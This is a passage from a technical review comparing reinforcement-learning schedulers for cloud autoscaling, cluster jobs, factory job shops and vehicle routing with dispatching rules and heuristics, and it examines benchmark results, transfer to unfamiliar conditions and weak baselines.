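| Variable, used in training (30–250) | 10.8 | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 1.9 ± 2.5 | 13% | 28% |
| Constant (about 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic (50–200) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Ramp (50 rising to 250) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
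| Bursty (50, with random spikes to 300) | 30.0 | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 8.1 ± 7.5 | 24% | 48% |
| Flash (80, one spike to 240) | 15.0 | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 18.9 ± 24.6 | 43% | 86% |

The rule was cheaper than both agents on every pattern, and on the three steadier unfamiliar patterns it had no violations that the agents could have avoided. On bursty traffic, which no agent had trained on, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more, and SAC had 73% fewer but cost 48% more. The spreads are small enough that all five PPO networks and all five SAC networks must have had fewer violations than the rule's 30.0. The better choice for bursty traffic therefore depends on how much a violation costs the operator.

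On flash traffic, the rule had fewer violations than the best agent, SAC (15.0 against 18.9), although according to the abstract it also trails the best agents there. The SAC networks differed so much that at least one must have done better than the rule, but an operator who trains a single network can't count on getting one that does. The only other pattern on which an agent had clearly fewer violations than the rule was the one used in training.

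Two of the algorithms did much worse. All five DDPG networks ended up running one replica whatever the traffic. This cost at most about half as much as the rule but led to more than 100 violations on every pattern except constant traffic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues exclude methods with 100 or more violations when they name the cheapest. On constant traffic DDPG had only 0.9 violations, so by their criterion it beat the rule there.

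The researchers blame the conversion from a continuous output to five fixed changes. A small adjustment to the network's output usually leaves the action the same, so training gets little information about which way to adjust it. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAC uses the same conversion and had the fewest violations on bursty traffic. Training was also short, at 50,000 decisions or about 208 simulated hours, and the researchers acknowledge that more training might change the gaps between algorithms.

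The absolute figures in the study are inconsistent. At the stated price of one cent per replica per step, a single replica would cost $2.40 over a run of 240 steps, but the published figure is $0.0011. Some violation counts approach 1,000, although a run has only 240 steps in which a violation could occur. The relative costs are more trustworthy because they match the average numbers of replicas. The simulator imitates one service on a small test cluster and may miss network delays, machine failures and competition from other programs.

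### The "transfer tax" and spare capacity

Zhang, Sun and colleagues use the term "transfer tax" for the extra resources that the more robust agents consume. SAC handled bursty traffic better than PPO but ran 3.2 to 3.8 replicas on average, compared with 2.7 to 3.2 for PPO. The researchers argue that the rule avoids this tax because it was never trained on any traffic. The table partly supports this, since PPO cost 13% more than the rule on PPO's training pattern and 18% to 43% more on the others.

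However, the experiment doesn't isolate how much performance the agents lose when tested on traffic patterns they weren't trained on. That would require training further agents on each test pattern, as Mao and colleagues did for Decima when they compared a network trained at the wrong arrival rate with one trained at the right rate. The rule also gets worse when traffic changes, going from no violations on steady traffic to 30.0 on bursty traffic. That is nearly as many as the random policy's 33.4, though at less than half the cost.

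Spare capacity would explain the agents' better results on bursty traffic more simply than the proactive scaling that Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the agents learned from experience. Judging by the published costs, the rule averaged about 2.3 replicas on this traffic, PPO 2.8 and SAC 3.4. If three replicas are already running when traffic jumps to 300 requests, CPU rises only to 75% and nothing is overloaded. Proactive scaling is also doubtful in this set-up because the spikes follow a Poisson process, so the time since the last spike doesn't help predict the next one, and the agents' six inputs describe only the present moment.

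A rule can keep spare replicas too. Under the simulator's formulas, a target of 30% would hold two replicas instead of one at the quiet level of 50 requests a minute. A target of 85% would need only one replica for constant traffic of 100 requests, at half the cost. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call their rule calibrated, but they chose 70% because it is a common production setting and report no other value. A lower target might or might not have matched PPO's violations at the same cost. This is a serious gap because the team's main criticism of earlier work is that it compared networks with uncalibrated rules.

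### What the networks take as input

In the autoscaling test, only the traffic changed. A job scheduler may also have to handle more machines or longer queues than in training, and some neural networks can't accept the larger input.

DeepRM, one of the earliest schedulers built on deep RL, represents the cluster as an image. *A New Approach for Resource Scheduling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes this layout and improves on it. The columns are units of processor and memory, the rows are the coming time steps, and coloured blocks mark what the running jobs will occupy. Next to this are a fixed number of slots, each showing one waiting job as a block whose width is the job's demand and whose height is its duration. Once the slots are full, any other waiting jobs appear only as a count. The network either picks a slot, which places that job in the cluster,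 or picks "move on", which shifts the image up by one time step.

The reward at each step is −Σ 1/T_j, where T_j is the ideal duration of job j and the sum covers all unfinished jobs. A job with an ideal duration of 2 steps that takes 6 to finish contributes 6 × (−1/2) = −3 in total. This total is the negative of the job's slowdown, which is its actual time divided by its ideal time, so the network learns to keep the average slowdown low.

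Ye and colleagues gave their version of DeepRM 10 slots and trained it to imitate shortest-job-first before RL began. On artificial jobs, both their version and the original DeepRM had lower average slowdowns than shortest-job-first at every load they tested. But a cluster with more processors needs a wider image, and therefore a new network. Other researchers have since examined DeepRM with formal verification.

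*RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) removed the fixed positions. This scheduler for supercomputer queues uses the same small network to score each waiting job in turn, based on the job's attributes, such as the processors and time it requests, and on the processors currently free. The job with the highest score goes first. In form, RLScheduler is therefore a dispatching rule, with a network of fewer than 1,000 parameters in place of the formula. It considers at most 128 jobs, choosing the earliest arrivals if more are waiting.

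Decima needs a richer input because the urgency of a stage depends on the stages after it. Mao and colleagues give each stage v a vector e_v, computed from the vectors of the stages that wait for it:

e_v = g( Σ_u f(e_u) ) + x_v

The vector x_v holds the stage's own input numbers, the sum covers the stages that depend directly on v, and f and g are small networks that Decima reuses for every stage. The calculation starts at the final stages and works backwards. With suitable f and g, it can find the critical path, which is the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. For example, if a stage with 3 minutes of work comes before two parallel stages of 5 and 2 minutes, the critical path is 3 + 5 = 8 minutes. Finding this path requires taking a maximum, which Mao and colleagues found that networks without g couldn't learn to do.

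Decima then summarises each job and the whole cluster in the same way, and another small network turns the stage, job and cluster vectors into a score q_v for stage v. The probability of choosing stage v is exp(q_v) / Σ exp(q_u), where the sum covers the stages that are ready to run. If two stages are ready and have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen. Decima's network accepts any number of jobs, but experiments are needed to test whether it schedules a larger cluster well.

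### Moving a policy to another cluster

Zhang, Dai and colleagues trained RLScheduler separately on four job logs, two from real clusters (recorded in 1998 and 2002) and two artificial. They tested each network on the other three logs and on a fifth, from a machine with 163,840 processors at Argonne National Laboratory. They measured average bounded slowdown, which counts running times under 10 seconds as 10 so that very short jobs don't dominate the average. They ran every test with and without backfilling, which lets a job start early if it doesn't delay the first job in the queue. They concluded that the networks could be used on logs they hadn't been trained on without making catastrophic decisions, and would do no worse than an unsuitable rule.

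There were 32 such transfers. In 5 of them, the network beat the best of five rules for that log. But an operator can't pick the best rule after seeing the results, so it is fairer to compare the networks with a single rule used everywhere. The strongest candidate is F1, which runs the job with the lowest score first:

score = log₁₀(r) × n + 870 × log₁₀(s)

Here r is the requested running time, n the number of processors and s the submission time. Other researchers had fitted this formula to many simulated schedules, so it is a short learned rule, like the one Google found by automated search for its Borg clusters. The networks beat F1 in 6 of 8 comparisons on the logs they had trained on (5 using the poorer of two results that the paper gives for the 2002 log), but in only 7 of 32 on unfamiliar logs. Each result averages ten stretches of 1,024 jobs with no measure of spread, so the narrow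 wins and losses mean little, but the overall drop is large.

The claim about catastrophes mostly holds. No transferred network had a slowdown more than about 2.5 times that of the best rule for the log, whereas the worst rule on one artificial log had a slowdown 86 times that of the best. A rule that does well on one log can also do badly on another. With backfilling, shortest-job-first was the best of the five rules on one artificial log and the worst on the 1998 log. But one transfer exceeded the limit that Zhang, Dai and colleagues claimed. The network trained on the 1998 log had a slowdown of 4.56 on the Argonne log with backfilling, compared with 4.12 for the worst rule. An operator who doesn't know which rule to use might therefore be safer with a transferred network, while one who already uses F1 would usually do worse by switching.

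Decima performed almost as well when trained with fewer jobs or executors as when trained at full scale. Mao and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 150 jobs and 10,000 executors. A version trained with 15 times fewer jobs averaged 3,540 seconds per job, compared with 3,290 for a version trained at full scale. A version trained with 10 times fewer executors averaged 630 seconds, compared with 610. Both differences are smaller than the spread around the averages. The tests did not include a heuristic, so they don't show whether Decima would still outperform one.

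Changes in how jobs arrived did more harm. A version of the network trained on batches, in which all jobs are present from the start, learned to put off large jobs. When jobs kept arriving, it did worse than the tuned heuristic once the load passed 65%. Mao and colleagues trained another version on mixed arrival rates. Adding the current average time between arrivals as an input cut its average job completion time from 82.3 to 76.6 seconds, 16% below the tuned heuristic's.

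Results from more recent work are similarly mixed. *SCALE* (2026) describes an RL scheduler for AI agent workflows that is trained on a small cluster and runs on larger ones without retraining. According to the paper, this requires more than a network that accepts any cluster size, because training must also regularise the network's internal representations. The scheduler has not yet been tested on physical hardware or at much larger scales. *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling* (2026) tests an RL scheduler on jobs with many parallel stages and jobs dominated by one long chain, using four mixes of machines. The scheduler behaved consistently on some combinations of job shape and machine mix and broke down on others.

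*Decentralized Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization (DD-PPO) for High Performance Computing Scheduling* (2025) presents another RL scheduler for supercomputers and warns that such schedulers can generalise poorly across environments. It also describes Decima as a poor fit for supercomputers, because Decima relies on changing a job's share of the machine while the job runs.

### Weak baselines and a rival's test

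*What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026), a review, finds that half of the scheduling papers it collected highlight RL's potential to beat traditional heuristics such as first come, first served, but that rule is a weak baseline. On one of RLScheduler's artificial logs without backfilling, the average slowdown was 7,274 with first come, first served, 258 with the F1 heuristic and 255 with RLScheduler. RLScheduler therefore beat first come, first served by a factor of about 29, but improved on F1 by only about 1%.

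Mao and colleagues chose a much stronger opponent for Decima. Their tuned heuristic gives job i this share of the executors:

T_i^α / Σ_j T_j^α

Each job i gets a share of the executors proportional to T_i^α, where T_i is the job's total work. With α = 0, all jobs get equal shares, and with α = 1, larger jobs get proportionally more. The best value was usually about −1, which favours small jobs. If two jobs contain 1 and 4 hours of work, the smaller one then gets 80% of the executors. On a real Spark cluster with 25 worker machines, tuning α improved average completion time by 11% over equal shares, and Decima improved on the tuned heuristic by another 21%.

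Mao and colleagues retuned α for every experiment, which is more tuning than an operator could manage. Even when they moved Decima from a light load to a heavy one, they didn't test a heuristic tuned for the light load. The comparison therefore measures how much the shift hurt the network, but not how much it would hurt a rule calibrated once and left alone. RLScale-Bench doesn't answer this question either, because its rule has only one setting throughout.

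Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, write that deep RL schedulers are highly sensitive to the distribution of jobs and often perform poorly on a different system. This claim comes from their review of earlier work, and for poor transfer they cite the RLScheduler paper, which itself concluded that transfer is safe. They are also promoting a competing method, MARS, a search-based solver for supercomputer queues that needs no training. At each decision, it simulates the results of up to 161 orderings of the queue, all produced by known rules, and chooses one within 15 seconds. An operator can change its objective by rewriting the reward function. MARS needs a lot of computing power, since the researchers ran 250 searches in parallel for each decision. The largest jobs also mostly did worse than under the rule in production use.

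The paper's own test of RLScheduler is better evidence than its summary of the literature. The test involved retraining RLScheduler on the 2020 log of Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne, and running it on Theta's 2021 log and the 2024 log of Polaris, a smaller machine there. On both test logs, jobs waited longer under RLScheduler than under any of the rules, or even under a policy that picked one of the 161 orderings at random.

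Some details of the test put the network at a disadvantage. Kurkure and colleagues trained it to minimise bounded slowdown but judged it on waiting time. This mismatch can't account for the whole result, because F1 also targets bounded slowdown and still had shorter waits than the production rule. The rules could also rank 256 waiting jobs at once, a limit chosen because it worked well on the same two logs, whereas RLScheduler considers 128 by default. The biggest problem is that they report no result for the 2020 log, so it is unclear whether the network handled only the new year's jobs badly or never learned to schedule Theta well.

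## Simulation experiments on factory job scheduling

Most jobs on a computing cluster can run on any free processor, but a part in a factory usually has to visit particular machines in a fixed order. Starting one part now can therefore delay another at a different machine hours later. Researchers test factory schedulers mainly on the job shop problem, where each operation needs one particular machine, and the flexible job shop problem, where several machines may be able to do the same operation, some faster than others.

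An n × m shop has n jobs and m machines. All durations are known, and a machine handles one operation at a time and finishes it without interruption. The usual objective in both problems is to minimize the makespan.

### How a learned dispatcher builds a schedule

Many learned schedulers represent the shop as a disjunctive graph, in which every operation is a node. Arrows connect the consecutive operations of each job, and undirected links connect operations that need the same machine. The schedule is complete once the scheduler has given every undirected link a direction by deciding which of the two operations goes first.

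The scheduler places one operation at a time. If it puts operation j of job i on machine m, the operation finishes at

FT_ij = max(FT_i,j−1, AT_m) + D_ijm

where FT_i,j−1 is the finish time of the job's previous operation, AT_m is the time at which the machine becomes available and D_ijm is the operation's duration on that machine.

Suppose job A needs machine 1 for 2 hours and then machine 2 for 1 hour, while job B needs machine 1 for 3 hours and then machine 2 for 4 hours. The SPT rule starts A first. B then finishes on machine 1 at hour 5 and on machine 2 at hour 9. Another common rule, most work remaining, starts the job with the most processing time left, which is B. B then finishes at hour 7 and A at hour 8, giving the shortest possible makespan.

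A learned dispatcher scores the options with a network instead of a rule. The network in *RESCHED* uses only four kinds of input: when each operation can start, when each machine becomes available, how long the operation takes on each suitable machine, and the shortest of those durations. It measures the first two from the earliest available time at each step, so the numbers don't grow as the schedule gets longer. The network scores every possible pairing of an operation with a machine, converts the scores into probabilities and chooses one pairing. The program then calculates the finish time, removes the operation from the graph and treats the rest as a new, smaller problem.

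During training, the reward for each decision is the lower bound on the makespan before the decision minus the bound after it. The bound assumes that every remaining operation starts as soon as the previous one in its job finishes and runs on its fastest machine. In the example, the bound starts at 7 hours, the length of job B. If the network starts with A and then schedules B's first operation, the bound rises to 9, so the network gets a reward of −2 at the second decision instead of the last. The rewards add up to the initial bound minus the final makespan, which is −2 for the 9-hour schedule and −1 for the 8-hour one.

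### Learning to Dispatch and the Taillard benchmark

This approach goes back to Learning to Dispatch (L2D) (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020). *Unraveling the Rainbow* (Corrêa, Jesus and colleagues, 2025) describes L2D as the first learned job-shop scheduler that could handle shops of any size. L2D applies a graph neural network to the disjunctive graph and trains the network with PPO, one of the algorithms in the autoscaling benchmark. Later networks, including HGNN and DANIEL (both 2023), extended the idea to flexible job shops.

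Whether L2D beats dispatching rules depends on whose scores for the rules one uses, though papers routinely cite it as evidence that learned dispatchers do. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) and *RESCHED* both report results on Taillard's (1993) job shops, which come in eight sizes from 15 × 15 to 100 × 20. The table gives average optimality gaps, in per cent, relative to the best known schedules. CDQAC is van Remmerden and colleagues' own scheduler, which learns from random schedules.

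| Method | Scores from | 15 × 15 | 30 × 20 | 100 × 20 | Mean of all eight sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most work remaining | van Remmerden and colleagues | 18.9 | 24.8 | 8.3 | 19.4 |
| Most work remaining | *RESCHED* | 56.7 | 63.9 | 32.9 | 52.2 |
| L2D | van Remmerden and colleagues | 28.1 | 35.2 | 13.3 | 27.3 |
| L2D | *RESCHED* | 26.0 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 27.1 |
| DANIEL | van Remmerden and colleagues | 19.0 | 23.2 | 7.3 | 18.2 |
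| RESCHED, trained on 10 × 10 | *RESCHED* | 15.7 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| CDQAC, trained on 10 × 5, one schedule | van Remmerden and colleagues | 15.0 | 21.2 | 5.3 | 15.2 |
| CDQAC, best of 100 schedules | van Remmerden and colleagues | 10.4 | 17.9 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| Constraint solver | van Remmerden and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The two papers report nearly the same gap for L2D, but their figures for the same dispatching rule differ by 33 percentage points. L2D's gap is half the rule's if we use the higher figure, but the rule beats L2D at every size if we use the lower one. Even so, van Remmerden and colleagues write in their introduction that L2D can outperform standard dispatching rules.

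The most likely cause is a difference in how the programs apply the rule. Suppose job C needs machine 1 for 5 hours and then machine 2 for 5, while job D needs only machine 2, for 3 hours. A program that follows a clock considers only operations that can start now, so D starts on machine 2 immediately, C follows at hour 5, and both jobs are done by hour 10. A program without a clock schedules both of C's operations first, because C still has more work left than D after its first operation. Machine 2 is then booked from hour 5 to hour 10, and D is placed after C and finishes at hour 13. The formulation used by van Remmerden and colleagues includes only machines that are currently free, whereas *RESCHED* deliberately drops that restriction. If each team ran the rule within its own formulation, this would explain much of the difference.

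The newer network's average lead over the most-work-remaining rule also depends on which paper's scores are used. The lead is 35 points by the network's own paper's scores but only about 2 points by the other paper's. By the other paper's scores, the network still beats the rule at seven sizes but loses at 100 × 20, the largest size and the furthest from the 10 × 10 shops used in training. CDQAC beats the rule at all eight sizes by either set of scores.

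The solver is far ahead on small shops, but on the largest, the best of 100 CDQAC schedules is slightly better than the solver's. The solver's time limit is uncertain because the two papers give the same solver gaps at seven of the eight sizes, but one states a limit of 30 minutes and the other an hour.

### Value-based and policy-gradient training

Mean results on these shops are also relevant to a dispute about training algorithms. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO directly adjust the probability of each choice. Value-based methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) estimate the total future reward of each available choice and select the one with the highest estimate. Corrêa and colleagues used HGNN's graph design to compare PPO with DQN and seven DQN extensions. They trained each version separately on five shop sizes, from 6 × 6 to 20 × 10, with a new random shop in every round of training.

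Neither family was consistently better. PPO's gap averaged 8.2% over seven sizes of random job shop, compared with 9.7% for DQN and 8.6% for its best extension. On flexible job shops, the gap was 6.5% for PPO and 5.8% for the best extension. The extensions had brought large gains on video games but made only small, inconsistent differences here.

On Taillard's shops, PPO's gap depended less on the training size than DQN's. PPO's gap was between 17.8% and 19.0% whether it had trained on 6 × 6, 10 × 5 or 20 × 10 shops, while DQN's was 21.3%, 28.5% and 21.7%, respectively. Corrêa and colleagues tested no dispatching rules, but van Remmerden and colleagues report a gap of 19.4% for the most-work-remaining rule. Of the 27 networks in this comparison, 22 had a larger gap than that, two of them by less than 0.1 percentage points.

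### Larger shops and different durations

The networks have a clearer advantage in flexible job shops. *RESCHED* reports tests on two kinds of artificial shop. In the first, an operation takes a similar time on every suitable machine, while in the second it may take 2 hours on one machine and 90 on another. The table shows gaps on 40 × 10 shops relative to a solver given 30 minutes per shop. Each network had trained only on smaller shops.

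| Method | Similar durations across machines | Unrelated durations |
|---|---|---|
| SPT rule | 21.7% | 38.7% |
| Most work remaining | 13.4% | 108.7% |
| HGNN, trained on 10 × 5 | 14.2% | 109.9% |
| DANIEL, trained on 10 × 5 | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| DANIEL, trained on 20 × 10 | 1.5% | −1.7% |
| RESCHED, trained on 10 × 5 | 2.5% | −2.4% |
| RESCHED, trained on 20 × 10 | 1.6% | −4.6% |

On the first kind of shop, the RESCHED network does 0.9 points worse when trained on 10 × 5 instead of 20 × 10, and DANIEL does 2.1 points worse. Both still beat the better rule by around 10 points or more. HGNN, the oldest network in the table, does slightly worse than the most-work-remaining rule on both kinds of shop, so not every network beats the rules on larger shops.

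Most work remaining is the better rule when durations are similar across machines, but by far the worse one when they are unrelated. This is probably because choosing a fast machine matters much more in the second case, and a rule that ranks job-machine pairings by duration does so automatically. A factory that had chosen most work remaining based on the first kind of shop would have had much worse schedules in the second, even though the rule has no trained parameters.

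Networks can also transfer to shops that other researchers designed. The RESCHED network, trained on 10 × 5 shops with similar durations, had a gap of 9.1% on Brandimarte's flexible job shops, compared with 28.9% for the best dispatching rule in the paper. Its lead was smaller on three sets by Hurink and colleagues, with gaps of 15.5% against 18.6%, 10.2% against 13.9%, and 3.5% against 4.2%. According to van Remmerden and colleagues, a constraint solver did better, with average gaps of 1.5% or less on all four sets, but it needed 11 to 24 minutes per shop, while the networks took about a second.

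Gaps from different papers aren't always comparable. *RESCHED* reports a gap of 13.6% for DANIEL on Brandimarte's shops, while *DredRL* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.6%. The first figure is the average of the individual shops' percentage gaps. The second is the gap between average makespans, which gives shops with long schedules more weight, and it uses a different reference schedule.

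Zhao and colleagues ran the transfer tests with the largest shops, training on sizes up to 20 × 10 and testing on sizes up to 100 × 10 and 200 × 5. Their scheduler uses a diffusion policy to score each possible pairing. The policy starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by the state of the shop. On the two largest sizes with similar durations, the scheduler's best schedules were about 2.7% shorter than those a solver found in 30 minutes. With unrelated durations, they were 5.2% and 0.7% longer than the solver's.

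At these sizes, sampling many schedules and keeping the best can be worse than building one greedily. On 200 × 5 shops with unrelated durations, DANIEL's gap rose from 0.8% with greedy decoding to 20.7% with sampling. Each schedule involves around a thousand decisions, so every sample probably contains many choices the network rated as inferior.

Zhao and colleagues included no dispatching rules in these tests, so the results don't show whether the network would beat a rule on very large shops. They also left out the RESCHED network. Its own paper reports smaller gaps with sampling on seven of the eight smaller test sets that the two papers share. The diffusion step contributed little, since replacing it with an ordinary network raised the average gap only from 23.4% to 23.6%.

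They also tested shops in which actual durations vary randomly around the expected ones. With greedy decoding, their scheduler's makespans were 1.5% to 3.5% longer than the solver's at three of four sizes and 3.6% shorter at the fourth. With sampling, its makespans were shorter than the solver's at all four. But a factory can run only one schedule, so sampling helps only if someone can identify the best sample before the durations are known.

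### Learning from random schedules

The networks described so far learn by trial and error in a simulator. In offline RL, the network learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and can't try new ones. Suppose the records show that an operation led to rewards of −3 on machine 1 and −5 on machine 2, but never show it running on machine 3. The network may estimate that machine 3 is best, and it will get no further experience to correct that estimate if it is wrong.

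CDQAC, the offline scheduler of van Remmerden and colleagues, counters this with a penalty on optimistic estimates. For a recorded choice a in state s, the penalty is proportional to

log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)

where Q is the estimated total of future rewards and the sum covers every available choice. If the recorded choice has an estimate of −3 and the only alternative, which nobody tried, has an estimate of 0, this expression is about 3.05. Lowering the untried choice's estimate to −4 reduces it to about 0.31. Training therefore pushes down the value of choices that the records don't support.

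The researchers generated 500 flexible job shops for each training size and scheduled them with dispatching rules, with a genetic algorithm (a search method that combines and mutates schedules), and at random. The networks that learned from the random schedules did best, even though those schedules were poor, with the best of them averaging a gap of 28.2%.

| Source of training schedules | Mean gap of CDQAC, one schedule per shop |
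|---|---|
| Random choices | 10.7 ± 0.5% |
| Dispatching rules and genetic algorithm | 11.3 ± 1.3% |
| Dispatching rules | 12.3 ± 1.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.1 ± 2.1% |

The differences are small compared with the spread, so the evidence that random schedules are good enough is stronger than the evidence that they are best. The random schedules contained 7.7 times as many different combinations of state and choice as those built by rules. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the result to this broader coverage, which gave the network more evidence about the consequences of bad decisions.

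They tested this explanation by giving each recorded schedule a 10% chance of being cut off at every step, which left much less random data about the later stages. For networks trained on 10 × 5 shops, the gap rose from 11.6% to 39.1% with random data and from 11.9% to 27.4% with data generated by rules. Factory records produced under a single rule would also cover few alternatives, so collecting more of them might not help much.

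The paper says that CDQAC consistently outperforms the heuristics that produced its data, but CDQAC beats the genetic algorithm, one of those heuristics, only when it draws 100 schedules and keeps the best. The genetic algorithm's schedules had an average gap of 6.7%, smaller than any single-schedule result in the table, though the algorithm takes minutes for each shop.

CDQAC transferred well to larger shops but was harder to train on them. After training on 10 × 5 shops, it had a gap of 3.2% on 40 × 10 shops, compared with 3.7% for DANIEL and 14.6% for the best rule tested. When both networks were trained on 20 × 10 shops and tested on new ones of the same size, CDQAC had a gap of 4.3% and DANIEL 1.3%. CDQAC's training didn't converge reliably at that size because each step had up to 200 possible pairings and each recorded decision provided direct evidence about only one of them.

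It also needed little data. Ten training shops gave almost the same results as 500, whereas the RESCHED network trained on one or two million generated shops. A factory would still need a simple model of its machines and durations to calculate the makespans of the random schedules, but the network doesn't have to interact with that model during training.

### Letting the network choose only between rules

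A more cautious design keeps the dispatching rules and trains a network to switch between them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals*, the network chooses among ten rule combinations whenever an operation finishes or a job arrives. Each combination ranks jobs by shortest or longest processing time, first or last arrival, or most work remaining, then gives the chosen operation to the machine that would process it fastest or the one that would finish it earliest.

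The simulated shop has six machines, starts with 5 or 15 jobs, and receives another 15 or 25 at random times. In one set of tests, durations are spread evenly. In another, 15% of the jobs are much longer than the rest and one machine is faster than the others. The paper reports that the network beat every individual rule in its set. However, the network was trained and tested on the same configurations, so the result doesn't show how well it switches between rules when conditions change.

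The design limits the network to assignments that at least one of the ten combinations would make. This excludes many absurd decisions, as well as good ones that no rule in the set would make, though designers can add more rules.

Having the network choose among established rules doesn't guarantee that it will do as well as the worst of them. Suppose two identical machines have two 6-hour jobs and three 2-hour jobs. Shortest first and longest first both finish everything in 10 hours. If the network uses longest first for the first choice and shortest first for the rest, one machine runs a 6-hour job while the other runs the three short ones. The second 6-hour job then starts at hour 6 and finishes at hour 12, which makes the schedule 20% longer than under either rule alone. Graham's bound limits the makespan to 15 hours here, but it doesn't cover flexible job shops whose machines differ.

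The network can also encounter situations that were not in its training. Its input includes only the first 40 unfinished jobs, so when the queue is longer, it chooses a rule without information about the remaining jobs, even though the rule may pick one of them.

A weaker restriction, called action masking, removes only the choices that are impossible at the moment. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) apply it to simulated job shops with random arrivals and breakdowns. Before each decision, the program sets the probability of every impossible action to zero, so the network can't send a job to a broken machine. They report shorter makespans than several dispatching rules. Engineers can add a new prohibition to such a mask without retraining the network, but the mask doesn't help the network choose the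 best remaining action under the new conditions.

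## Benchmark experiments on vehicle routing and fleet assignment

Delivery planners choose the order of stops on a route, much as factory schedulers choose the order of jobs on a machine. Most neural networks for routing add one stop at a time, similar to how L2D builds a factory schedule. Their errors are easy to measure because public benchmarks include best known solutions for problems with up to 100,000 stops.

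### Two routing problems and two simple rules

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip that visits every stop once. If c(i, j) is the distance from stop i to stop j, a trip that visits n stops in the order π_0, π_1, …, π_{n−1} has length

c(π_0, π_1) + … + c(π_{n−2}, π_{n−1}) + c(π_{n−1}, π_0)

In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), vehicles of capacity Q start and finish at a depot. Each customer has a demand and is served by exactly one vehicle, and the total demand on a route can't exceed Q. The objective is to minimise the total distance travelled. The problem is NP-hard.

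Under the nearest neighbour rule, a van always drives to the closest unvisited stop. Suppose a depot stands on a straight road, with customers 2, 8 and 9 km to the east and 3 and 15 km to the west. The van drives 2 km east, then 5 km back to the nearer customer in the west, because the next one in the east is 6 km away. It then visits the two remaining customers in the east, drives 24 km to the last one in the west and returns 15 km to the depot. The trip is 58 km long, 21% longer than the shortest trip of 48 km, in which the van visits every customer on one side before crossing to the other.

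Random insertion takes the customers in random order and inserts each one at the point in the trip where it adds the least distance. If the customers are on a straight road and the order is 8 km east of the depot, 3 km west, 9 km east, 15 km west and 2 km east, the additions are 16, 6, 2, 24 and 0 km, for a total of 48 km. On a straight road, this rule always finds the shortest trip because each new customer either lies on the existing route or extends one end of it. On a two-dimensional map, early insertions can leave the trip with a poor overall shape that later insertions don't correct.

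Nearest neighbour performs worse when vans have limited capacity. If each customer wants one pallet and a van holds three, one route to the east and one to the west still total 48 km. Nearest neighbour fills the first van with the customers at 2 east, 3 west and 8 east, which leaves the farthest customer on each side for the second. Its two routes total 74 km, 54% more than necessary.

### How a neural routing solver chooses the next stop

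*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) examines how several well-known networks choose the next stop. One of them, the Attention Model (AM) from 2019, has a multi-layer encoder and a much smaller decoder. The encoder processes the whole map once and turns each stop into a vector that also reflects the other stops. The decoder combines the vectors for the starting stop, the current stop and the whole map, and uses the result to score every unvisited stop. The program excludes stops whose demand exceeds the vehicle's remaining capacity. With greedy decoding, the vehicle goes to the highest-scoring stop still allowed, and the decoder runs again.

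The Attention Model (AM) is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the trip's length as its reward. POMO, from 2020, has a similar design, but in training it builds many trips on each map, each from a different starting stop, since a round trip has the same length wherever it starts.

LEHD and L2C-Insert use supervised learning instead, training a network to copy decisions from good solutions. LEHD has a one-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder, so it recomputes the relations between the current stop, the start and the unvisited stops at every step. L2C-Insert is a learned version of insertion. It takes the unvisited stop closest to the last one placed and uses its network to select that stop's position in the trip.

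### The survey's two test procedures

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 neural solvers and tests some of them in two ways. The older procedure uses TSP maps with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cities placed uniformly at random, and runs each network with the settings its developers reported for that size. On 1,000 cities, the networks that build a trip in one pass had gaps of 1.6% to 6.7%, compared with 13.1% for random insertion and 25.0% for nearest neighbour.

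The new procedure uses 228 TSP maps and 110 CVRP instances from public collections. They include the cities of whole countries, circuit layouts and clustered maps from an earlier challenge for solver developers. Nobody altered these maps to defeat a particular solver. Each network trained only on uniform maps and has to handle every size with greedy decoding and no further training. A network fails on a map if it runs out of memory, takes more than ten hours or produces a gap above 100%. The table shows average TSP gaps, with the number of maps solved in brackets where a network failed on some.

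| Method | Training | Uniform, 1,000 cities | Public maps, under 1,000 | Public maps, 1,000 to 10,000 | Public maps, 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | none | 25.0% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Random insertion | none | 13.1% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| LEHD | supervised | 3.1% | 4.9% | 20.1% (106 of 109) | 49.4% (11 of 50) |
| L2C-Insert | supervised | 4.8% | 4.4% | 18.1% | 30.9% |
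| ICAM | RL | 1.6% | 6.5% | 16.6% | 21.3% (19 of 50) |
| ELG | RL | not reported | 6.1% | 18.1% (108 of 109) | 21.7% (6 of 50) |
| INViT | RL | 5.2% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 11.5% (42 of 50) |
| L2R | RL | 4.5% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% |

All six networks beat both rules on public maps with fewer than 1,000 cities. Between 1,000 and 10,000 cities, random insertion beats four of the six. Ba and colleagues count only one of these four networks as worse than the rule, because they compare each network with the rule that builds trips the same way, and only L2C-Insert works by insertion, but a dispatcher has no reason to make that distinction. The averages also leave out the maps on which a network failed, so LEHD's average of 49.4% covers only the 11 largest maps that it solved.

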